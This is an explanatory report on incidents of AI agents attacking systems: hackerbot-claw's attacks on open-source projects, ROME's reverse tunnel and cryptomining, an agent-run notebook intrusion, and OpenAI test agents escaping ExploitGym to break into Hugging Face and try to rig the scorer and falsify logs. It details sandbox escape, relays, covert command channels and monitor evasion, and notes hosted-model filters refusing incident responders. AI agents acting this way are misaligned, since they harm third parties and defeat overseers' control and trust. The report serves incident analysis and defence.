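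On 28 February, hackerbot-claw left a message on the project presenting itself as a helper that had found the token and revoked it. The deletions began about 20 hours later. Robert attributes them to the same token and, if that is correct, the message was false.

Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March an attacker used the remaining access to distribute malicious versions of Trivy's software. BoostSecurity does not attribute the later attack to an AI agent.

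### Did a model run the account?

The profile is the most direct evidence, but anyone could have written it. Pillar Security found that it also contained a scoreboard that updated automatically after each attack, though an ordinary script could do that too.

The attacks themselves are better evidence. The account adapted its method to each project's build instructions. It made six attempts at awesome-go over 18 hours, correcting its approach after the first four failed. One of its messages to Datadog's AI system referred to specific instructions Datadog had given that system. Coding agents do this kind of work well, but a skilled person could also have done it in ten days, perhaps with a model writing some of the code.

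According to Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, the attacks needed no human operator but were probably the work of a penetration tester, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Both can be true if a person chose the goal and let an agent pursue it. The profile supports this reading because it described a catalogue of 47 kinds of weakness for the agent to look for, which means somebody had built a tool for attacking projects.

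A model probably did much of the work, though it is much less certain how closely a person supervised it. Pillar Security reports that the agent's instruction set is public, but instructions written in advance would not show how often a person stepped in, and most of the other evidence comes from the targets' side.

### What ROME's developers found

ROME's developers trained it to do programming and other computer tasks, partly through reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers' long technical paper on ROME, *Let It Flow* (2025), devotes about a page to unsafe behaviour.

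Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some like cryptomining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its own records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

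In what the team calls the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. A reverse tunnel allows the computer at the other end to send commands back in. Firewalls often check incoming connections more strictly than outgoing ones, so a tunnel opened from inside can get past them. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors the team had set aside for training. The team says these actions were neither part of the agent's instructions nor needed for its tasks.

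All of this happened on the developers' own servers, so they paid for the mining. The team's sandbox software could restrict each sandbox's network access, but the paper does not explain whether the restrictions were too loose or the agent got around them.

The team responded mainly by changing the training data. It sorted the incidents in its logs into categories, then built tasks that contained security traps. In one example, an agent editing code could take a shortcut by changing protected system files. The team paired such tasks with examples of an agent completing them safely, and used these in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. The paper's account of the episode doesn't give the number of incidents before or after these changes, so it is hard to judge how well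 they worked.

### What remains unclear about ROME

The comparison of logs is good evidence that the agent's code produced the traffic, though it would be much stronger if the team had published the logs. The team does not identify the miner's wallet address or the owner of the outside machine. If the wallet belonged to an employee or a known criminal, a person was probably behind the mining, whereas an address that the agent had invented or copied from a tutorial would suggest that no person was behind it.

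The agent that did the mining may not have been ROME itself. The team attributes the mining to reinforcement learning but describes it in a section about preparing training data, and other models, including Claude, generated some of that data.

The team calls the mining and the tunnel "instrumental side effects" of training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* takes this to mean that the agent mined to score higher, but the paper doesn't report that mining improved any score. Live Science also suggests that the model's training data may have included material on mining, which is plausible because such material is common online.

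The episode attracted wide attention only in March 2026, more than two months after the paper appeared. A post on X that circulated as Alibaba's reply then gave a milder explanation. It said the model had been asked to investigate high processor use on a server, and had simulated a miner so that it would have a suspicious process to examine. If so, the agent was carrying out an assigned task in a way nobody wanted. But the post also said everything had stayed inside an isolated sandbox, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a tunnel to an outside address.

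### The intrusion through an exposed notebook

On 10 May 2026, Sysdig recorded an intrusion that began at a notebook. Its owner was running marimo's notebook software on a machine that anyone on the internet could reach, and had not fixed a known flaw that let visitors run commands. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes what followed:

1. At 18:23 UTC the intruder connected to the notebook, and within 30 seconds was searching the machine for credentials. The search turned up two for cloud services.
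2. At 19:26 the intruder used one of them at Amazon's cloud service and obtained a key to another server, which served as a gateway to an internal network.
3. At 19:30 the intruder opened the first of eight sessions on the gateway server. Over 113 seconds, these sessions examined the server and copied an internal database.

Clark says the whole intrusion took under an hour, but these times add up to about 69 minutes. Sysdig recorded no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the notebook session and the first request to Amazon.

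The intruder hid the later steps behind addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Clark concludes that the intruder was using Cloudflare Workers, a serverless platform that runs customers' small programs on machines around the world. Twelve requests to Amazon came from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, so a defender looking for many requests from a single address would have seen almost nothing unusual.

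This is a good example of a public service acting as a relay, which is rarely documented at notebook hosts and demo spaces. Clark doesn't say who owned the Cloudflare account or whether it was free. Cloudflare's virtual private network also hides customers' IP addresses, and Clark doesn't explain how Sysdig ruled it out.

### How Sysdig inferred that an agent was at work

Sysdig could see the intruder's commands but not the computer that sent them. Clark cites four features of the commands as evidence that a language model was writing them as the intrusion unfolded.

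First, the intruder seemed to improvise. Nothing on the gateway server showed which application used the database, yet the intruder asked for six tables by name, including one called "credential". Clark thinks a model guessed the names from its general knowledge of similar applications. But the intruder had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before the first of these requests. If that request worked, the intruder would have had the names without guessing. Even then, choosing a table from the list within eight seconds would be quick for a person.

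The second is a comment in Chinese among the commands, which Clark translates as "See what else we can do." Agents often write such notes while planning their next step. A person might write one too, but probably not while sending a new block of commands about every ten seconds from six different addresses.

Clark's third point is that the commands put dividers between results, discarded error messages and often cut long output short. A person at a keyboard rarely needs the dividers, and a thief's script would normally save everything. An agent benefits from all three, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

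Finally, the intruder used the results of each step to choose the next. For example, the intruder found a database password in a file and then logged in with it. Clark acknowledges that a well-written script could also do this.

A model probably wrote the commands during those 113 seconds, since a person is unlikely to have typed that fast and a fixed script is unlikely to have adapted that way. The pace and adaptation are much weaker evidence of who was in charge, because a person could have told the agent to copy the database, or moved the credentials from one tool to another during the long pause, without leaving a trace in Sysdig's recording.

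Clark attributes only the steps after the break-in to an agent, and describes the broader change as attackers replacing "their scripts with AI". *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) therefore overstates the agent's role. Sysdig reported another intrusion through the same notebook flaw on 29 May. Clark reports in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* that an agent broke out of a container and obtained credentials for the system that managed other containers.

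### Comparing the three cases

| | hackerbot-claw | ROME | Notebook intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Run code in open-source projects and obtain credentials | Unknown; the agent mined and opened a tunnel | Obtain credentials and copy a database |
| Who set the goal | Almost certainly a person | Apparently nobody, according to the developers | Probably a person |
| Human direction during the work | Unknown, perhaps little | None reported | Unknown, but possible during the 48-minute pause |
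| Shared services | GitHub's build runners, as a way to reach credentials | None; the servers were the developers' own | Cloudflare, as a relay |
| Evidence that an agent acted | The account's own description and its adapted attacks | The developers' comparison of firewall alerts with agent logs | The pace and form of the recorded commands |
| Main weakness of the evidence | It comes mostly from the targets and does not show whether a person stepped in | The team published few details and no logs | Sysdig saw only the commands that arrived |

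ROME is the only one of these cases that suggests an agent might abuse computing resources without anyone wanting it to, and it has the fewest published details. Its developers had the agent's logs, which could settle most of the open questions. Datadog and Sysdig published far more about what happened on the machines they watched, but neither could see whether a person was directing the agent as it worked. In the Hugging Face intrusion two months later, the developer had given its agents a goal and could examine its own records.

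## The July 2026 intrusion run from a public code sandbox

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face using a stranger's code sandbox, other people's accounts and several free websites. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn known security flaws into working attacks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specific flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked. The paper that introduced the test is dated 11 May 2026, according to the software developer Willison.

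Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both models for the test. On 8 July some of the agents got out of their closed test environment and reached the internet.

### How the attack unfolded

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The times of the first and last recovered actions come from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security reproduces that paper's summary. Organization 1 is OpenAI's name for a company that stores software packages.

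| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Earliest action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents first run their own commands in an application on Modal |
| 9 July, 18:59 | Agents first upload files to someone's account at Organization 1 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
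| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent internal information for the first time |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Agents connect the Modal application to Hugging Face's internal network |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy Hugging Face's private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |

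Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. This matches the table, since nearly 58 hours passed between the first internal information they obtained and their last recovered action. They spent the two days before that preparing, mostly on other companies' services.

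Hugging Face's record begins six hours before the agents, according to OpenAI, first ran their own commands on Modal. Hugging Face worked largely from logs it recovered from the Modal application, and those logs included ordinary submissions as well as commands. The earliest entries may therefore be submissions the agents sent while still working out how to take control.

### Taking over the CyberGym application

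The agents' base was an application that a Modal customer ran for CyberGym, which Axios' *Scoop* describes as the project behind ExploitGym. The application belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. Anyone could submit code for it to run, without logging in. Modal says customers can allow this but that it is never the default, so the customer must have chosen the setting, perhaps to make it easier for researchers to submit their work.

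A source told Axios that the agents reached the application while trying to complete their own test. They probably found it when looking for material related to ExploitGym, rather than by searching the internet for any machine that would run their code.

The agents took control in stages. At 03:32 on 9 July, one posted instructions on the message board for exploiting the application, which graded submissions. Five hours later, agents ran their first commands through it. By 11:34 they had full administrative control inside the customer's container, but could send only one command with each submission. At 20:16 two agents had a continuous session, in which they could enter one command after another, and could pass traffic through the machine's internet connection.

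The agents never got out of that customer's container into Modal's own systems, though early reports left some confusion about this. Hugging Face updated its account on 29 July to clarify that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A day earlier, Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters had written that the agents had compromised one of Modal's customers, which is more accurate than saying they compromised Modal itself.

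Many agents then shared the application. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents began using it for online research on 9 July, and later as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI, and OpenAI gave the three researchers access to the agents' messages and reasoning. They report that agents built and maintained shared tools for getting online through the application, so an agent could use it without knowing how to break into it.

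### What the agents did from their base

OpenAI lists four ways in which the agents used the customer's container as a relay:

- They sent requests to other companies' services, using credentials that the owners had left exposed.
- They forwarded traffic through tunnels, which carry one connection inside another, and kept each tunnel open only briefly.
- They returned results through paste sites, where anyone can post text, and through webhooks, which are web addresses that accept incoming data.
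- They published results in public Hugging Face repositories, and shared data and tools with other agents.

Besides serving as a relay, the container could store and process what the agents took. On 12 July, an agent working in it used a forged access token to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a Hugging Face user's account. Agents later copied the file to OpenAI's test environment.

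At the start, the container had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal systems, and the agents got in through a public feature. Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload, and the agents uploaded datasets that made the servers disclose information and then run commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes this kind of processing as the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

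Once inside, the agents found a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach internal systems from elsewhere. Late on 12 July they used the key to connect the container on Modal to the VPN, so a machine rented by an unrelated customer could reach Hugging Face's internal systems as if it belonged to an employee. Less than two hours later the agents were copying private source code over that connection. They took four private repositories in all.

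They also used a build runner, though this one belonged to their target. On 13 July they proposed a change to a private Hugging Face code project in a draft pull request, which set off an automatic build. The build sent a signal over the network, presumably to show the agents that their code had run. The change never became part of Hugging Face's software.

### A public dataset as the command channel

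On 11 July the agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched commands from a public Hugging Face dataset. Every five seconds the program checked a file there, ran any new commands, and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Agents elsewhere could then read the results without connecting to the servers running the program.

This resembles the case of the mail-order firm, whose computer appears to visit a site its staff already use, but here the victim owned the site. Hugging Face's servers have good reason to contact the company's own site, so blocking it could have disrupted the company's work. The agents could also use the channel to control many servers at once. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets.

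The agents also stored stolen material in public repositories. OpenAI reports that the agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, examines two public repositories that the agents used this way. HiddenLayer counted 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including the agents' attack programs, the output of their commands, and stolen files.

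The two repositories also exposed Hugging Face to other attackers. The agents usually encrypted the secrets they collected, but HiddenLayer found working credentials that anyone who came across the repositories could have taken. One gave access to Hugging Face's cloud account for several hours. Another, for a database, would have worked until somebody replaced it. A criminal watching the repositories could have used these credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems without having to find a vulnerability.

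HiddenLayer's record also supports the METR and Redwood investigators' timeline. The uploads to the two repositories began at about 17:02 on 11 July and stopped at about 01:39 the next morning. Wijk and colleagues, working from different data, found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30. They think some outside process ended the runs, because so many stopped at once.

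### The account at Organization 1

From 9 to 13 July the agents also kept files in an Organization 1 user's account. They found the account's credentials in a public archive of a paste site at 18:14 on 9 July and uploaded their first files 45 minutes later, without having to break into Organization 1. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1's systems or data beyond the use of that account.

The agents used the account to store responses from other services, more credentials, and programs for attacking Hugging Face and OpenAI. An account like this works well as a staging base because it keeps files after the agent that uploaded them stops. This one was also public, so other agents and the machines they attacked could download from it.

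Some of the files were part of an attempt to rig the test. The agents uploaded an altered copy of a CyberGym program and got OpenAI's package store to save it under the real program's name. If the test system had loaded the altered copy, an agent could have taken control of its assigned target and passed. OpenAI found no evidence that any test loaded it.

OpenAI hasn't named Organization 1. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation published in September, reports that agents uploaded vulnerable container images to Docker Hub. Docker Hub fits OpenAI's description, so Organization 1 may be Docker.

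### Paste, screenshot and link services

According to Swarm traces, the agents could at first load web pages but could not fill in forms or send data. They got around this limit by using web services that do small jobs, such as taking screenshots. A screenshot service opens a page in its own browser, runs any program on the page, and returns a picture. The agents could therefore have the service make requests for them and read the answers from the picture.

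The agents also used a link shortener as storage. These services save a long web address and provide a short link to it. The agents split programs into pieces and saved them behind short links, with each link leading to the next. Swarm traces found almost a million of these links and reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other pieces of data, or about 12 links for each. If the agents created all the links during the five-day attack, they made about 200,000 a day.

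Swarm traces reports that Hugging Face confirmed the contents matched material from its own investigation. The number of links is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because many of the programs may never have run and others were probably copies. Some of the programs contained Hugging Face credentials, which the company had since revoked, and the links were still public more than two months later.

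The agents used these services as any visitor could and did not break into any of them, according to OpenAI's 28 July update. A list of permitted destinations, as Tuttle recommends, would not have stopped the agents if it had included the screenshot site.

### The web proxy of 26 May

Six weeks before the intrusion, other OpenAI agents had turned a Hugging Face Space into a web proxy. They were doing different research, and OpenAI has no evidence that the incident was connected to the July attack.

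These agents were looking for a particular file and had found six exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts. At 20:49 on 26 May they used one to publish a Space that fetched web pages on request. It was working four minutes later, and a minute after that an agent used it to search Google for the file. The search would have reached Google from Hugging Face's address, like the requests a news site gets when a demo on a Space summarises one of its articles.

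At 21:08 the agents used a different account to publish another proxy, and sent the request to create it through their existing proxy. Hugging Face therefore presumably received the request from one of its own machines.

Here the demo space was a relay in the strict sense. In July the agents instead used Hugging Face mainly to leave commands and results, while the container on Modal carried much of their traffic.

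### Which four accounts OpenAI counted

OpenAI's 28 July update said that the models had used four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident. The August report describes only two of them in any detail. It also describes several services that are not among the four.

| Outside service | Role | One of the four accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym application on Modal | Relay and staging base | Very likely, as the "outbound relay and staging path" |
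| Account at Organization 1 | Storage and staging | Very likely, as the account for data storage |
| Two accounts on services that OpenAI has not named | Agents only read their contents | Yes |
| Hugging Face accounts and datasets | Way in, storage and command channel | No, because OpenAI counted accounts on other services |
| Paste, screenshot and link services | Passing on requests, programs and results | No, because OpenAI reported no break-in to an account there |
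| Hugging Face Space used on 26 May | Web proxy | No, because it was part of other research work |

A person familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and colleagues that Modal was one of the four services, which supports the first row. OpenAI's August wording also supports it, because OpenAI used the word "relay" for the container on Modal but not for the account at Organization 1.

OpenAI wrote in July that the models had used exposed credentials to enter the four accounts, but the application on Modal required no login. According to the August report, an agent shared a CyberGym access key on the message board at 03:32 on 9 July, along with the instructions for exploiting the application. This may explain the discrepancy if some part of the application used a key even though its public address didn't require one. Alternatively, OpenAI's description may have fitted only three of the four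 accounts.

### The scale of the attack

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, according to its replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same total: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers and averaged more than five actions a minute.

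These figures count only what Hugging Face could reconstruct, and the real number of actions was probably much higher. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Some 700 of them joined the attack. If the total were only 17,613 actions, each attacker would have taken about 25 in several days. That is implausibly few, because most of the records of the agents' work that Wijk and colleagues reviewed were very long.

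The 700 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started. But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the message board during the main part of the attack, and more than 90% of them took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The number of agents helps to explain some odd behaviour that HiddenLayer noticed. The intruder wrote the same kind of program at least three times instead of reusing it, guessed file names that it could have looked up, and tried one attack on six copies of a server within six minutes. HiddenLayer thought this looked like an intruder with great ability, little memory and "no coherent strategy", though it also listed several instances of a model working in parallel as a possible reason. With hundreds of agents at work, some would have repeated each other's work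 even with a message board to coordinate them.

Most of the actions failed, Forlini reports, but this mattered little because the agents could try so many. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrative control in several of Hugging Face's computer clusters. HiddenLayer thinks a human team would normally have spread such work over weeks or months, because people need time to explore a network, build tools and decide on each step.

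The agents did less damage to Hugging Face's customers than their access would have allowed. The company found that the agents had read the contents of five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and had seen some technical records of searches. It found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that the agents were cautious when sending destructive commands to the cloud provider, always asking it to simulate the result instead of carrying out the command. But the agents also created new containers with broad privileges and changed a private code project.

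### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face believes the agents worked out that it might hold ExploitGym's solutions and broke in to steal them instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in July, writing that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The five datasets fit this explanation well, because they appear to contain challenges and solutions from the same family of tests.

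Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the required way, which ExploitGym estimates is the case for 30–40% of its target programs. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had also worked out how to produce the flags without attacking anything, so they effectively had the answers before they found a way into Hugging Face.

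The agents held back because, after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the scorer (the program that decides whether an agent has passed) to check how they had obtained each flag and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how this check worked and how to fool it. But OpenAI was not using such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out.

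Some of the files HiddenLayer recovered fit this explanation better than the idea that the agents were looking for answers. The agents had copied another AI agent's records from an earlier test, including its notes and the feedback from the program that checked its work. That feedback would be useful to someone studying a scorer. The agents also searched Hugging Face's systems for the name of the group that publishes the test's grading service.

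HiddenLayer was puzzled that the agents' tools did far more than they needed to find solutions. For instance, they listed everything in Hugging Face's cloud account and looked through backup copies of its disks. Wijk and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which is that one of the leading agents on the message board hoped Hugging Face's machines might also run the programs that ExploitGym asks agents to attack. If so, the agents could have replaced an impossible target with an easier one, as they were trying to do with the altered program at Organization 1. That aim would have given the agent reason to map the whole network. The agent found no such connection and seems to have lost interest in the attack.

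Wijk and colleagues, the METR and Redwood investigators, had better evidence of motive than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face could see what the agents did, while the investigators could also read the written reasoning of about 1,300 agents. But they had only six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to search the material. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

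The two explanations overlap, because a record of a successful run can reveal both a solution and how the scorer judged it. Individual agents may also have wanted different things. But the difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents had come only for solutions, the owners of the five datasets could have removed the motive by storing the solutions elsewhere. If Wijk and colleagues are right, agents that already had their flags would still have had a reason to break in.

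In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. They joined the attack anyway because they thought it would help the group's search for a way to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. This is evidence against Forlini's suggestion in July that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating.

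## How the July 2026 intrusion was noticed and traced

Hugging Face and OpenAI each noticed the agents inside their own systems and started separate investigations, which they combined on 20 July. Neither company has reported getting a warning from any of the services the agents used as bases.

### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from harmless oddities in its security alerts. The company says it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals. For example, a server that starts an unfamiliar program may just have a fault, and a login from a new address may come from a travelling employee. If both happen on the same server within an hour, a break-in is much more likely.

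The agents' many failures made the pattern harder to see. In a passage that skybrian quotes, Hugging Face says responders had to find the successful route among thousands of failed attempts while the agents kept trying new ones.

The weekend probably delayed the response too. The agents first obtained internal information early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face wrote the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If it meant Monday or later, the agents had been inside for nearly two days. Hugging Face also announced that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that alerts had not done so before. Its disclosure does not include the time of the first alert, so it is unclear how long an alert went unread.

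### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents could do. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that agents kept on OpenAI's package store, the server that supplied them with software. The team also found agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a port scan of many machines). Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The agents had made themselves administrators of the store the day before. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports.

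OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so staff who knew the test was running could have seen a port sweep as part of it. But the agents were supposed to attack only their assigned targets, which didn't include the package store.

The agents' heavy use of the package store knocked it offline late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that let the agents run commands on the server. They shut the server down, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

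OpenAI says the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not see why it mattered. The responders of 27 June had known about it, so the information evidently did not reach everyone who needed it. Staff fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the agents could still look for another and tell each other about it.

### The alert of 19 July

The next alert OpenAI mentions came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to the systems that manage identities and permissions. These requests came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at first nobody connected them with Hugging Face.

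Responders began stopping the ExploitGym tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Between the alert and the shutdown, agents took control of a machine underneath their test environment and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At 17:34, an agent solved an ExploitGym task in the intended way.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its role only about a week after the breach. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had left its own systems alone.

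OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, when it knew what to look for. An alert also only helps if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff on call let the test continue.

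No outside investigator has published a check of this account. METR (2026) excluded OpenAI's investigation process from its independent review, so the account of the alerts relies on OpenAI's own report. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, which may bring out more information.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, to ask as a customer whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Neither company yet knew that the intrusion came from OpenAI's own test.

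On 20 July, OpenAI's security team analysed a file that the agents had stored publicly at Organization 1, the unnamed company that stores software packages. The file led the team to the account where the agents kept their tools and stolen data, and the team found Hugging Face credentials there. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Willison (2026) calls this a favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

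Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face had found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account. The name pointed specifically to OpenAI, and the shared account meant that both companies were looking at the same intruder's storage. Matching credentials alone would not have shown that the intruder was the same, since two intruders can steal the same password.

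OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name and the account. If Hugging Face already had them on 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier by comparing technical details. During those three days, OpenAI's agents were still running and broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### What the other services noticed

Willison reproduces a statement that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, gave Reuters about the customer's open endpoint. In it, Bubna does not say when Modal learned of the misuse or whether its monitoring had detected anything. It is also not public whether the customer noticed the strangers who ran commands in the application for more than four days.

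Even less is known about Organization 1. OpenAI arranged to preserve the agents' files there and take them down. Since OpenAI discovered the account by analysing a file, it probably had no warning from Organization 1 or the account's owner.

The link-shortening service apparently had not removed the agents' links by September. Swarm traces began investigating on 11 September, when three of its members learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their start-up's product in June. While searching sites that scan web addresses, they found a chain of a dozen links. They then checked millions of the service's links from the period of the attack.

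Hugging Face already knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this set of links. These links may have made up a large share of the service's new links that week. The service's operator could have noticed the increase without understanding it, because each link held only a fragment of encoded text.

### Why the outside sandbox held the best evidence

While Hugging Face was fighting off the intrusion, it recovered some of the agents' logs from the container on Modal. According to Schneier on Security's excerpt, it reconstructed the attack mainly from these logs and matched them against records from its own servers. The excerpt does not explain how Hugging Face got the logs out of a container belonging to a Modal customer, or whether Modal helped.

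A victim's logs normally begin when an intruder's traffic arrives and trace it only as far back as the relay. The container's logs showed the other side of the relay, including the agents' preparations and commands. Hugging Face could therefore reconstruct the agents' actions from 9 July onward, starting two days before the agents obtained internal information from any of its servers.

Keeping tools, results and stolen data in one place let hundreds of agents share them, but it also let an outsider find everything together. OpenAI benefited in the same way from the Organization 1 account. The agents had encrypted much of their material, but they sometimes left the keys behind. Swarm traces found that the keys for some encrypted links were in other chains of links.

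Hugging Face was also lucky that the container still existed. If the agents had worked from a build runner or a free notebook, the provider might have deleted the machine and any logs on it before anyone looked. The agents' own test environments were also short-lived, and Hugging Face says the agents rebuilt their tools in each new one.

#### What hosts could keep

A provider can keep a record of a machine after deleting it. The most useful record would probably be small, showing which account started the machine, when it ran, and which addresses it exchanged data with. It would not need to include the customer's code or files.

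Modal's connection records might have identified the source of the attack. The agents reached the application through OpenAI's package store, so at least some of their requests probably came from an OpenAI address. An investigator with the records could then have asked OpenAI about that address, perhaps as early as 9 July. Nobody has said whether Modal kept such records or checked them.

Deciding how long to keep records is harder. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion 11 days after they first ran commands on Modal, so a host that deleted its records after a week would already have lost most of those from the attack. Keeping them for 30 days, as mybinder.org does with visitors' addresses, would have been enough for the attack, but not for the web proxy that other OpenAI agents had set up on 26 May, 55 days before the discovery.

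The provider also has to store the record outside the machine. The agents had full control of their container on Modal and could have altered any log inside it. OpenAI found that agents tried to erase or falsify the records of their own test runs to fool the automatic scorer. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. Swarm traces also found attempts to remove evidence. Hugging Face could check the recovered logs against its own, but only for actions that had reached its servers.

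Keeping more records puts honest users' privacy at risk. A list of every site a student's notebook contacted can reveal a good deal about the student, and an intruder might steal it. Limiting the record to connections and deleting it after a month or two would preserve most of its value to investigators.

### Hosted models would not analyse the attack

Hugging Face had too many records to read by hand, so it used language models to analyze them. It first tried leading commercial models, which run on their developers' machines, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained large numbers of real attack commands and programs. Hugging Face said the filters could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

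Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The model helped rebuild the timeline, decode the agents' programs and list the credentials the agents had touched. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

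Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. It says that it told the providers about the problem, and that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That caveat is reasonable, because the commands in the logs could do harm if misused, and a criminal could easily claim to be investigating an attack. Providers could verify security teams in advance, so that they would not have to judge such claims during an emergency.

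When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it thought the attacker might be using an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards had been bypassed. In fact, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its own models for the test, so the commercial filters that hindered Hugging Face did not affect the agents.

Smaller organisations may struggle to follow the advice. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for a company without Hugging Face's hardware. Another replied that four small desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2. Buying them would still be a considerable expense for an emergency that may never happen.

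### Would the signs of mining have given the agents away?

Build services learned to look for heavy processor use, connections to mining pools, bursts of new accounts and unpaid bills. The table applies these signs to the services the agents used in July. The last column is inference, because none of the providers has published its monitoring data.

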